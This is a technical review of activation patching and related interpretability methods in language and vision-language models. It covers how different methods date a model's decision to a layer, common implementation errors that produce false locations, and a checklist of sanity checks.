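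The results for visual tokens also fit this explanation. In the seven models with a mean crossover at 60% of the depth or earlier, patching the visual tokens alone produced at least 97% as many flips as patching everything. In the two with later crossovers, it produced 81% and 70% as many. Some information about the colour had apparently left the visual tokens by those later layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the higher figures in larger models to model size. But the crossover also came earlier in the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, at 37% and 57% of the depth, compared with 66% and 71% in the smaller versions, so the depth of the crossover could also explain the difference.

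### When the colour is not the first word

An early patch may not be the whole explanation, because even copying the activation after the final layer reproduces only the first token of the answer. If a model replies "The banana is blue", that token is "The", so the colour could stay the same whichever layer is patched.

Some of the paper's other figures suggest that this happened. At the final layer, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all tokens in InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, so many answers may have begun with another word. In InternVL2-8B, the visible colour outscored the remembered one at the last token in 58% of examples, yet the model answered correctly without intervention in 83.6% of the examples used to test steering. Lietzow and colleagues avoided this by scoring the next token and keeping only examples in which that token was the expected colour.

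The evidence supports patching at too early a layer as the main explanation for the Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT results, but nobody has yet repeated the original experiment at later layers. A repeat should ask for one-word answers and include the final layer. Copying the donor's activation there must reproduce the donor's first output token, so if the colour in the answer still doesn't change, the scoring or the code is wrong.

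Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that steering only the last token had no effect. This is weak evidence against the last token's role, because they computed the steering direction by averaging states over all tokens. Most of those are visual tokens, so the average may contain little information about how the last token represents a colour. In the SSU-Bench experiments, a direction computed from last-token states changed the verdict at the same layers where patching did.

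### Patching image, text and last token separately

A patching study of a vision-language model should test every layer and patch the visual tokens, the text tokens and the last token in separate runs. If patching the visual tokens stops having an effect many layers before patching the last token starts to have one, other positions must hold the information in between. Patching the text tokens can show whether they hold it.

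The text patch should exclude the last token, or the two results will be hard to separate. Different parts of the text may also need separate patches. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction to use one of them. Preventing the instruction tokens from attending to the picture or the passage did far more damage than preventing the generated tokens from doing so. Within the instruction, the words that named the source to use mattered, while "Answer the question with a single word" hardly did, although both were near the end of the prompt.

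This seems to conflict with the banana experiment, where text-only patches flipped only 0% to 2% of answers. But those patches were made at only one layer and left the recipient's picture in place, so later layers could read the colour again. Colour may also reach the last token directly from the image, as object names did in the experiments by Salazar and colleagues. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) supports a direct route in a similar conflict, since the heads at the last token that favoured the visual answer attended strongly to the image. Repeating the text-only patches across layers would help distinguish these explanations.

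The image patch should cover all visual tokens at first, because information about an object is often also found in tokens outside it. Cui and colleagues swapped the visual tokens of the left and right squares, but the answer did not reliably change. It changed immediately when they swapped whole strips of the picture, including the background around each square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping strips worked until about layer 23, where the last token begins to carry the colour.

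However, copying all visual tokens at every layer at once is as uninformative as copying the full sequence. If two inputs differ only in the picture, the proof by Gao and Gao applies, and the patched model must give the donor's answer.

### When the image enters at several depths

Even patching the visual tokens can fail if it is done too early. Cui and colleagues found that exchanging strips at the language model's input in Qwen3-VL-8B had no effect, whereas exchanging them from layer 1 onward changed the answer. Qwen3-VL adds more image features in its first layers, so after a copy at the input, the model still adds the recipient's features to the donor's visual tokens. Copying after the last of these additions replaces those features too.

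An input-only copy misses different information depending on the model's design. It would leave the recipient's fine detail in place in the original DeepStack, but not in Qwen3-VL, because the later entries there cover the same grid as the first, according to Du and colleagues.

Visual tokens can have a late effect even when image information enters the language model early. Pixtral-12B receives the image only at the input, yet exchanging strips worked only at layers 8 to 17. Cui and colleagues infer that its language model computes the order of the objects itself. To test whether Qwen3-VL's language model also does this, or whether the information enters late, they removed the order information from the vision encoder's output. The language model then produced its own order information, but only in layers 12 to 23, long after layer 1.

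### When the image enters through cross-attention

Models with cross-attention need a different kind of image patch because the image has no positions in the language model's sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how each text position instead receives a weighted sum of the encoder's image vectors. Each cross-attention layer can take these vectors directly from the encoder's output.

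After a last-token copy, any later cross-attention layer still attends to the recipient's image. In Llama-3.2-Vision, these layers are spread through the network, so this can continue until close to the end. The curve might therefore rise in several steps or plateau late, even if the last token received much of the donor's information early.

The guarantee for full-sequence patches changes too:

| How the image enters | Where to patch the image | When copying all sequence positions must reproduce the donor's next token |
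|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens at the input | visual-token states, at any layer | at any layer |
| Visual tokens with later additions | visual-token states, after the last addition | after the last addition |
| Cross-attention | the encoder's output, as read by chosen layers | after the last cross-attention layer |

In a cross-attention model, therefore, if a full-sequence patch at a middle layer reproduces the donor's answer, the model has already taken in what it needs from the image by that layer. A researcher can also give the donor's encoder output only to the cross-attention layers above a chosen depth, which shows how much the answer depends on what those layers read from the image.

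Liu and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-Vision, the cross-attention at layer 3 was the component most strongly associated with correct answers, which suggests that the model takes in important image information early. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports that successive cross-attention layers attend to much the same parts of the image. Later layers may therefore repeat information the model already has, but attention weights alone can't show whether those layers affect the answer.

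The most useful text position to patch can also differ between model designs. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that patching attention heads at the position of the correct answer option had a strong effect in BLIP, which uses cross-attention. In LLaVA, they found no heads that mattered consistently across tasks when they patched at that position, but they found six when they patched at the "Assistant:" marker, which introduces the model's reply.

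## Do other methods place the decision at the same layer?

Researchers also use probes, the logit lens and attention knockout to find the layer where a model settles a decision. These methods often identify a different layer than patching does. The results can all be correct because each method detects a different event.

Suppose a model has 20 layers and only two numbers in the last token's state matter. One, $u$, carries the property under study. The other, $v$, is the only one that the output matrix uses, and it equals the logit difference. Both start at 0. In the donor run, an attention head adds 0.1 to $u$ at layer 8, and other heads add 0.9 at layer 12. In the recipient run, the same heads add −0.1 and −0.9. In both runs, a feed-forward block at layer 16 adds $4u$ to $v$, so the donor run ends with a logit difference of 4 and the recipient run with −4.

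| Method | What it dates | Result in this example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | when the property becomes readable | separates the two runs from layer 8 on | 8 |
| Attention knockout | when information moves | removes 10% of the gap at layer 8 and 90% at layer 12 | 12 |
| Patching | when the state is enough to change the output | transfer is 0.1 after layers 8–11 and 1 from layer 12 on | 12 |
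| Logit lens | when the output matrix would favour the answer | a tie through layer 15, the right answer from layer 16 on | 16 |

Patching after layer 8 has little effect because the heads at layer 12 still read the recipient's input and subtract 0.9. The relevant information is at the patched position in this case, although *PatchLens* states that an unchanged output means it was encoded elsewhere.

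The gaps between methods can be small. In the "able" or "unable" task, where patching flipped the answer from around layer 15 onward, Bhattacharyya and Wein found that probes on several attention heads were already almost perfect at layers 13 and 14. In SSU-Bench, patching, steering and knockout roughly agreed on the layer, while the probe placed the decision up to six layers earlier. For factual recall, *MicroLens* (2026) cites a finding by Geva and colleagues that attention moves a subject's attributes to the last token at specific layers, and reports seeing the same transfer with lenses.

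### Patching and the logit lens in multiple-choice questions

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) applied both patching and the logit lens to Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, using the same questions. The donor and recipient prompts listed the correct option under different letters. Copying the last-token state changed the answer at layer 24 and later, with weaker effects at layers 22 and 23 on one dataset. A single attention head at layer 24 accounted for most of this effect. In the logit lens, however, the score of the correct letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. The researchers suggest that the model needs a few layers to turn the information into a higher score for the letter, as in the example above.

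The layer found by patching also depended on the pair of prompts. When the donor prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, the copied state clearly promoted the new letter only from layer 29. This was because the model first favoured A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letters at layer 29, as the logit lens showed. Replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, while keeping the correct option in the same place, also gave layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues infer that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 its symbol. Similarly, other studies with reversed rules found that the last token carried a judgement before it carried an answer word.

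### Readable information that a patch cannot use

A probe can also find the decision earlier in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the correct option. In the middle layers, the probe succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". When the researchers shuffled the letters, the probe at the line break still identified the correct option's position but not its new letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt, in later layers.

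They then copied only the part of the state that the probe used. This had almost no effect at the line break but fully restored the donor's answer at the last token. They conclude that the signal at the line break does not control the answer by itself.

That result concerns the probe's directions, and the position may still matter. Copying the whole state at the line breaks after individual options gave transfer between 0.70 and 1.02 in seven of eight comparisons and 0.18 in the other. These copies covered the correct option and the one exchanged with it, so they don't directly repeat the test after the last option. But they show that the answer can depend on an earlier position even when patching the probe's directions fails.

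A probe can also read the answer at layers where activation patching doesn't change the prediction. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which has no language model, to count black shapes. It predicts from an extra position called the CLS token, which gathers information from the image patches much as the last token does from a prompt. A probe read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

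The results were reversed for the patches that held a shape. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly from these patches, yet copying a patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one shape could change the prediction from 1 to 2. This happened even when the receiving image already had the same shape at that position. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy was above 90%, but copying had no effect. Copying a patch after the last layer cannot change the prediction, because the prediction depends only on the CLS token. The middle-layer results are more informative because they show that a state can affect the answer without containing it in a form that a simple classifier can read.

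Probing the last token can be even less informative about where the model settles its decision. In several vision-language models, for example, a probe identified the spatial relation from the first layer.

### Copying a state from one task into another

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, compared patching with a trained version of the logit lens in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The tuned lens first passes the state through a linear map and a shift, fitted separately for each layer:

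$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_l$ and a bias $b_l$ for each layer $l$, trained so that the decoded result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for differences in coordinates between layers, but it also makes the lens more like a probe, which may pick up information before the model has converted it to the form its output matrix uses.

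The tuned lens and the logit lens can disagree sharply in the early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer, while the logit lens mostly predicted rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens's training caused its preference for common tokens by reducing the influence of "the" on the lens by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

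In the patching experiment, the donor prompt asked whether a text was positive or negative, and the recipient prompt was a question from the MMLU benchmark with options A to D. Each prompt included four worked examples. The researchers copied the donor's state into the recipient at the position where the model produces its answer. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the recipient's letters. When they did it beyond a transition in the middle of the network, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

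The tuned lens was used to predict this transition as the earliest layer where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the available options (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). The options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of a model's layers. Averaged over prompts, the predicted layer matched the layer where the patched output changed in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B.

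In Llama 3 8B, the rule placed the transition too late because it required an exact list of the answer options, and the patched output changed before that list appeared. In the sentiment task, the middle layers ranked "neutral" highly although it was not an option, and in one example it was still second at layer 28 of 32. For MMLU, one of the four letters sometimes appeared in lower case.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the transition as a change from collecting the options to choosing between them. The patching result supports only part of this, because they recorded whether the output was one of the donor's two options, not whether it was the donor's own answer. A state that carried only the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" would produce the same curve as one that carried the chosen answer. Counting how often the output matched the donor's own answer would show whether the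 model still had to choose after the transition.

A lens can also show the final answer too early. On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer. The lens would therefore show the right answer for a positive text long before the model had distinguished that text from a negative one.

### When the ranking of options settles

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use the ordinary logit lens to date the model's commitment to an option. They describe the hard decision layer as the point after which the ranking of the options stays stable. Their formal definition is the layer with the largest drop in average rank:

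$$l_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_l \left(\bar{r}_{l-1} - \bar{r}_l\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}_l$ is the average rank (from 1 to 4) at layer $l$ of the option the model finally chooses. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would select the largest rise.) The tests covered 100 questions from each of four datasets. For two of the datasets, the table shows the average rank just before and at the decision layer.

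| Model | Decision layer | QASC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 2.72 → 1.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 2.09 → 1.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 2.52 → 1.09 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 2.54 → 1.90 |

The layer was the same across datasets, except on the graduate-level SuperGPQA, where it was 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite.

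As with a transfer curve, the end of this curve is fixed, because the option the model finally chooses must have rank 1 at the last layer. A random ranking would give that option an average rank of 2.5, so every model has a layer with the largest drop, whether or not it settles on an answer there. In Qwen3-4B, nearly the whole drop happens at layer 25, which is good evidence that the ranking changes abruptly. In Llama, the chosen option still had an average rank of 1.97 on MMLU-Pro at the decision layer, so the ranking was far from settled.

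No intervention on the models' internal states supports the claim that they commit at this layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on each dataset, and the layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. This shows that the measurement is stable under further training, but not that the state at that layer is enough to determine the answer. Repeating the experiment with last-token patching would test this. If these models resemble Olmo, transfer should rise a few layers before the ranking changes.

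### Is the located layer the best place to change the model?

Researchers often locate a behaviour to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by changing one feed-forward weight matrix. An edit might make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden".

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where such edits work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

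ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at other layers. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, because ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit is not further evidence for a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the same issue.

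The result doesn't apply directly to last-token patching, because an edit changes the weights for every input while a copied state changes a single run. Later work on steering, which is closer to patching, also found that a layer where the decision can be read may be a poor place to change it. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave two small models a question and two documents with conflicting answers. A direction in each model's internal states showed which document the model was using, with a score of 0.99 at layer 13 of Qwen 0.8B and 0.98 at layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B (guessing would score 0.5). Adding this direction to Qwen's states switched 41 of 200 answers to the second document and one to the first. In Gemma, steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction. Part of the difference may be due to where they steered, which was only the response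 in Gemma but both the end of the prompt and the response in Qwen.

The best layer also depends on the change a researcher wants. Whether Qwen's reply mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction, which was most readable at layer 17. Steering along that direction made the model mention the conflict in up to 29 of 109 cases where the reply had left it out despite an instruction to include it, and adding a second direction raised this to 46.

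Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal propose saving computation by removing the layers after the decision layer, up to 14 of Llama's 32. Their measurements show that this would lower accuracy. On QASC, Llama's logit-lens accuracy was 0.59 after the decision layer and 0.74 at the final layer. Qwen's was 0.70 and 0.72, but with options labelled in Roman numerals it was 0.57 and 0.77.

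## Which mistakes produce a false location?

A transfer curve can point to the wrong layer because of a bug in the code. Even correct code can produce a false location, because a copied state may create conditions that never arise in a normal run. Checking the guaranteed values at the two ends of the curve reveals only some of these problems.

### A state from the wrong depth

A model with 32 layers has 33 states at each position, counting the vector before the first layer, so it is easy to pair a layer with the wrong saved state. If the code overwrites the output of each layer with the donor's state from one layer later, such as layer 12 with the state from after layer 13, the whole curve appears one layer too early. The shift may not be visible at the ends of the curve, where transfer is often flat. A self-patch, which uses the same code to copy the recipient's own states, exposes the error.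 Layer 13 then processes its own output a second time, which changes the scores, whereas correct code leaves them unchanged.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports a larger error of this kind. The study appends either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to the same question. It copies states from the correct run into the incorrect run at the input to each layer and measures how much of the correct token's score returns. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the transfer.

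| Model | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 |

The paper traces the StableLM-2 result to misaligned indices, which made patching insert a nearly final state at every depth. It excludes that model and treats the results from the other two as valid evidence that no single layer holds the distinction between right and wrong answers.

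The design of the pairs, however, rules out a rising transfer curve, whichever positions are patched. The study's formula for the patch doesn't specify a position, but its other measurements are taken at the appended answer, which is the last token. The two inputs are identical up to that token, and earlier positions cannot attend to it, so all earlier states are the same in both runs. Copying the last token's state at any layer, including the first, therefore makes the recipient run match the donor run from that layer on, and transfer must be 1 at every layer. Copying all positions gives the same result. Copying only earlier positions changes nothing, so transfer must be 0 at every layer.

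The usual starting value of 0 doesn't apply here because the last tokens differ. Full transfer in StableLM-2 is therefore not a sign of an error by itself, although according to the paper a valid patch cannot recover the answer at the first layer. The spread across questions is a sign of an error, because every question should give exactly 1. A valid last-token patch must also give 1 at the late end, so the LLaMA-2 and Mistral results cannot come from one. If the patch was applied at an earlier position instead, a mean near 0 would be correct, but a standard deviation of almost 1 would not. Rounding errors divided by very small gaps could explain that standard deviation. In either case, the flat LLaMA-2 curve is not evidence about where that model distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

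The study also reports that asking the software to return all hidden states can install hooks (functions that run at each layer) on the same layers as the patch. The two sets of hooks may then call each other until the program crashes or returns invalid numbers without a warning.

### Keys and values left over from another run

Stored keys and values can be reused only for the positions before the last token. The last token also attends to itself, and its keys and values change above the patched layer. If the code reuses the old ones, later layers mix donor and recipient information at that position. The curve may then rise too late even though both of its ends are correct. The end at the last layer is correct because no attention follows a copy made after that layer.

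Leftover values distort the result more when a researcher patches earlier positions, such as the visual tokens. The later positions keep using values from the recipient's old image, so the patch seems to have no effect at any layer. The researcher could mistake this for evidence that the information had already moved elsewhere.

If the stored cache also includes the last token from the unpatched run, processing that token again adds a second copy to the sequence. Some software extends the cache in place, so each run in a sweep can leave another entry for the next. A self-patch reveals the extra copy, and repeating the first layer at the end of the sweep reveals the accumulation. In models with linear attention, a researcher cannot fix the problem by deleting the last token's entry. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) explains that the linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 keep a fixed-size state that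 summarises all previous tokens. The code has to save that state before the model processes the last token.

The most direct check is to recompute some results without a cache. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for 102 scores from a steering experiment, and the scores changed by at most 0.06 nats (natural-log units of probability).

Runs can differ slightly even when the code is correct. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that runs with and without a cache diverge in 16-bit arithmetic. Copying hidden states between them recovered almost none of the difference (median −0.019%), which the paper attributes to rounding errors in the cached keys and values. But if the patch and the score were at the same token, a copy after the last layer should have recovered all of it, so the null result needs to be checked with a patch there. All runs in a comparison should also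 use the same settings and hardware. Laubrock found differences of up to 0.10 nats between two types of graphics processor, and compared each patched run only with its own unpatched runs.

### Positions and last tokens that don't match

When two inputs differ in length, their last tokens have different indices, so code that reuses the donor's index can write the state onto the wrong token. Padding after the text causes a similar error, because the final index then belongs to a padding token, which doesn't affect the answer. In both cases, copying the state after the last layer leaves the next-token scores unchanged, so transfer there is 0 instead of 1.

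Even when the patch is at the right token, the copied state can carry the donor's position, as it does in GPT-2. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A copied residual-stream state gets the recipient's rotation, but a key copied from a cache usually keeps the donor's. A key rotated for position 57 and placed at position 60 therefore looks three tokens further away than it is.

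Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding pairs of unequal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies drug names, kept only the 168 sets of prompts in which every version had the same number of tokens. Others align the inputs by content. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, the learned prefix moves every prompt token to a later position, so the code matches identical tokens and never patches the prefix. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* aligns section markers and interpolates between them. Interpolation can pair different words in the middle of a section, but this doesn't affect a patch at the last token.

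Two prompts can also end in different template tokens, for instance if only one chat format adds an empty reasoning block. The copied state then carries information about the format from the start, which may account for some of the transfer. The format may also change which token begins the answer, such as "Yes" with or without a leading space. Laubrock adds the probabilities of both spellings. Printing the last few tokens of each input reveals most of these mismatches.

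### Normalising twice or not at all

Before the output matrix, a model rescales the last token's state. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each component by a learned gain $g$:

$$\text{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}$$

In many software libraries, the last saved state has already been through the final normalisation. If the code writes it back after the final layer, the model normalises it again. Suppose the state is (1, 1), the gains are (2, 0.5), and the logit difference is the first component minus five times the second. Normalising once gives (2, 0.5) and a logit difference of −0.5. Normalising again gives about (2.74, 0.17) and a logit difference of 1.9, so the preferred answer changes. This error affects only the last point on the curve, which is no longer 1.

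Omitting the normalisation is harder to notice if the researcher computes all scores by hand from saved states. Every score is then wrong in the same way, and the curve still ends at 1. The researcher can detect the error by comparing the hand-computed scores of the unpatched runs with the model's own output.

### Mixed states that neither run would produce

A technically correct patch can still mislead because it combines parts of two runs. There are clear examples in Laubrock's study, which compares models before and after supervised fine-tuning and copies states from one version into the other. In one task, the models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study measures performance by $d'$, which is 0 when the answers don't separate the two kinds of text and negative when they order them the wrong way round.

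On textbook summaries, the 32-layer Apertus model scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Copying the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the text into the original model at layer 12 lowered the score to −0.48, a transfer of about 1.9 times the fine-tuning effect. In a related test, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. The hybrid scored 0.73, better than either version, when only the first layer came from the fine-tuned model, and −0.50, worse than either, when the first eight did.

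Laubrock repeated the second test with factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, and every Apertus hybrid stayed within 0.02 of the range between the two. Combining the versions therefore doesn't always disrupt them. However, the factual judgments were far from chance, and small disturbances can easily reorder judgments near chance. Laubrock did not test a near-chance task that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, which would separate these explanations. The hybrids also mix two sets of weights, so they don't show how often an ordinary patch within one model goes outside the range.

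Copying states between two versions of a model also means that a patch at a late layer is no longer guaranteed to transfer the full difference, because the versions have different final normalisations and output matrices. When Laubrock copied the original model's states at all positions into the fine-tuned Apertus at layers 24 to 32, only about 60% to 87% of the difference transferred.

When a last-token state is copied between runs of the same model, the state itself is normal, and only its combination with the recipient's earlier tokens is new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from normal states into harmless ones and ones that activate a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers can tell the two apart by adding hidden pathways to four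 models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention.

Measuring how far the altered state lay from normal ones did not identify which successes depended on a hidden pathway. On a pronoun task, a nearest-neighbour measure scored 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. Liu and Chen did better by holding later neurons within their ranges from normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside those ranges. This is reassuring, but the test is unreliable when every neuron in a pathway stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

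### Later layers that compensate

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and the reversal grew with the strength of the earlier contribution. Patching a single layer's contribution can therefore have a smaller effect than the contribution's size suggests.

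Copying the whole last-token state largely avoids this compensation, because the next layer receives the donor's total and can correct it as it did in the donor run. The rest comes from later attention heads that read the recipient's earlier tokens, like the suppressing head in the toy model.

Researchers disagree about whether such compensation is a repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the undisturbed model, so removing their target also removes their opposition to it. Either way, the measured effect can be misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures a component's compensation by repeating an intervention with that component held fixed and comparing the two outputs. The same test would work after a patch.

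Patching in one direction can hide how much a position matters. In another task, Laubrock asked models to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Copying the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B's states at the statement into the original model transferred at most 19% of the improvement from fine-tuning. This result is less certain because the original model put only 19% of its probability on the two answer words. Copying the original model's states into the fine-tuned model reduced $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11 and to 0.20 at layer 14. The fine-tuned states at the statement seem necessary for the improvement but not sufficient.

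### Choosing pairs and layers by their results

The usual filter for correctly answered pairs favours confident decisions. Liu and Chen require an absolute logit difference above 1, and *What's in a Name?* requires a probability gap above 0.1. If less confident decisions form at other layers, the curve will not show it. Plotting pairs with small and large gaps separately can reveal such a difference among the pairs that remain. For the excluded pairs, a researcher can plot the raw change in logit difference, which avoids dividing by a small gap.

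*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) patches 42 causal questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly, using donors it answered correctly. But it copies the activation after the last layer, which forces the model to give the donor's answer. Accuracy then depends only on whether that answer is also right for the recipient, so it cannot locate the failure.

The largest effect in a sweep tends to overstate the true effect, so *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) selects layers and positions on one set of cases and tests them on others. It matches its 33 cases in which a hint changed the answer with 33 controls on the same subjects.

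### Decisions reached over many generated tokens

A copy at the last input token happens before the model writes anything. If the answer comes after several hundred tokens of reasoning, both runs may start with the same word, such as "Let", leaving almost no gap in the next-token scores. If the final answer is scored instead, the model may work out the recipient's answer again, because every generated token can attend to the recipient's full input. A flat curve is then weak evidence about which layer the model decides at.

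The copy can still affect later tokens through the keys and values at the patched position. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) altered a feed-forward output just before a numerical answer. The model still wrote the digit 1, but its preference for what came next changed. Only the keys and values in layers 30 to 35 could carry the change, because the model had computed those in layers 0 to 29 before the alteration. Swapping the values alone accounted for about 54% of the shift, and swapping the keys alone for about 14%.

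Copying the activation at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers to pass the change on to later tokens. Transfer for those tokens can therefore fall towards 0, as in the earlier two-digit example, unless the first generated token changes and affects the rest of the answer.

Generation can also introduce a bug, because the patching hook runs again for every new token. Unless the code restricts the patch to the prompt, it writes the donor's state onto every generated token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), whose models could write up to 4,096 tokens, applies this restriction.

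To study a decision made during reasoning, researchers have to intervene after the prompt. They can patch the last token before the final answer, but this may only show where the model reads a conclusion it has already written. *KV-Cache Patching* swaps the keys and values of both prompt and generated tokens, and *DecodeShare* (2026) intervenes on states during generation.

### A short checklist

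1. **Self-patch.** Copy the recipient's own state into the recipient run at every layer. The scores should stay the same apart from rounding. This check also passes if the patch never takes effect, so it is not enough by itself.
2. **Both ends.** Transfer should be 0 before the first layer if the last tokens and their position vectors match. After the last layer, it should be 1 for the first answer token. If the donor is a different version of the model, the second value is not guaranteed.
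3. **Unrelated donor.** Copy a state from another input that has the same answer as the recipient. Transfer should stay near 0. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) adds a test of specificity, in which the donor's state must shift the answer by more than 1 nat when a constraint applies and by no more than 1 nat when the prompt omits it.
4. **Both directions.** Exchange donor and recipient and plot the two curves separately. If they differ, check whether later layers still use the recipient's input or compensate for the copy before naming a layer.

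## Can a layer found in one model be compared with a layer found in another?

For the text pairs in SSU-Bench, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues placed the midpoint layer at 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and at 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B. The raw layer numbers are hard to compare because the models have different numbers of layers. Researchers usually convert them to relative depth, the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. The relative depths are 70.3% and 67.9%, so the decision appears to come slightly later in the larger model.

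Mixing formulas can reverse that order. Some studies divide by the number of layers minus one, so that the last layer of a model numbered from 0 has a depth of exactly 100%. This formula gives InternVL3 a depth of 19/27 = 70.4%. A reader who compared that figure with the other model's depth from a study that divides by the full number of layers would conclude that the decision comes later in InternVL3. Dividing by the number of layers minus one for both models restores the order but shrinks the gap from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1.

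Both gaps are smaller than the experiment can resolve. One layer is 1.6 points of depth in the 64-layer model and 3.6 points in the 28-layer model. The midpoint is also rounded up to a whole layer, which shifts it more in the shallower model. A line drawn through the measured values may cross one half up to a layer earlier. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two layers, rounding adds an average of 0.8 points in the 64-layer model and 1.8 in the 28-layer model.

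### Which layers to count

A layer number is also ambiguous by itself, because researchers number layers from 0 or from 1 and copy the state before or after a layer. The ambiguity disappears if $c$ is the number of layers that have already updated the copied state, $L$ is the total, and relative depth is

$$d = \frac{c}{L}$$

The same state can have three different labels:

| Numbering starts at | State copied | Value of $c$ for layer $l$ | Label when $c = 45$ |
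|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | after the layer | $l + 1$ | 44 |
| 0 | before the layer | $l$ | 45 |
| 1 | after the layer | $l$ | 45 |
| 1 | before the layer | $l - 1$ | 46 |

A two-layer mismatch changes relative depth by 3.1 percentage points in a 64-layer model and 7.1 in a 28-layer one. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copy the state after the layer and seem to number layers from 0, since one of their interventions covers layers 0 to 45. If so, the two midpoints fall after 46 of 64 layers (71.9%) and 20 of 28 (71.4%), so their relative depths are almost the same.

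*Inside VLM Chart Reading* divides the layer number by the number of layers minus one, while *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) numbers the layers from 1 and divides by the full count. Unless otherwise noted, percentages in this section are the published layer number divided by the full count.

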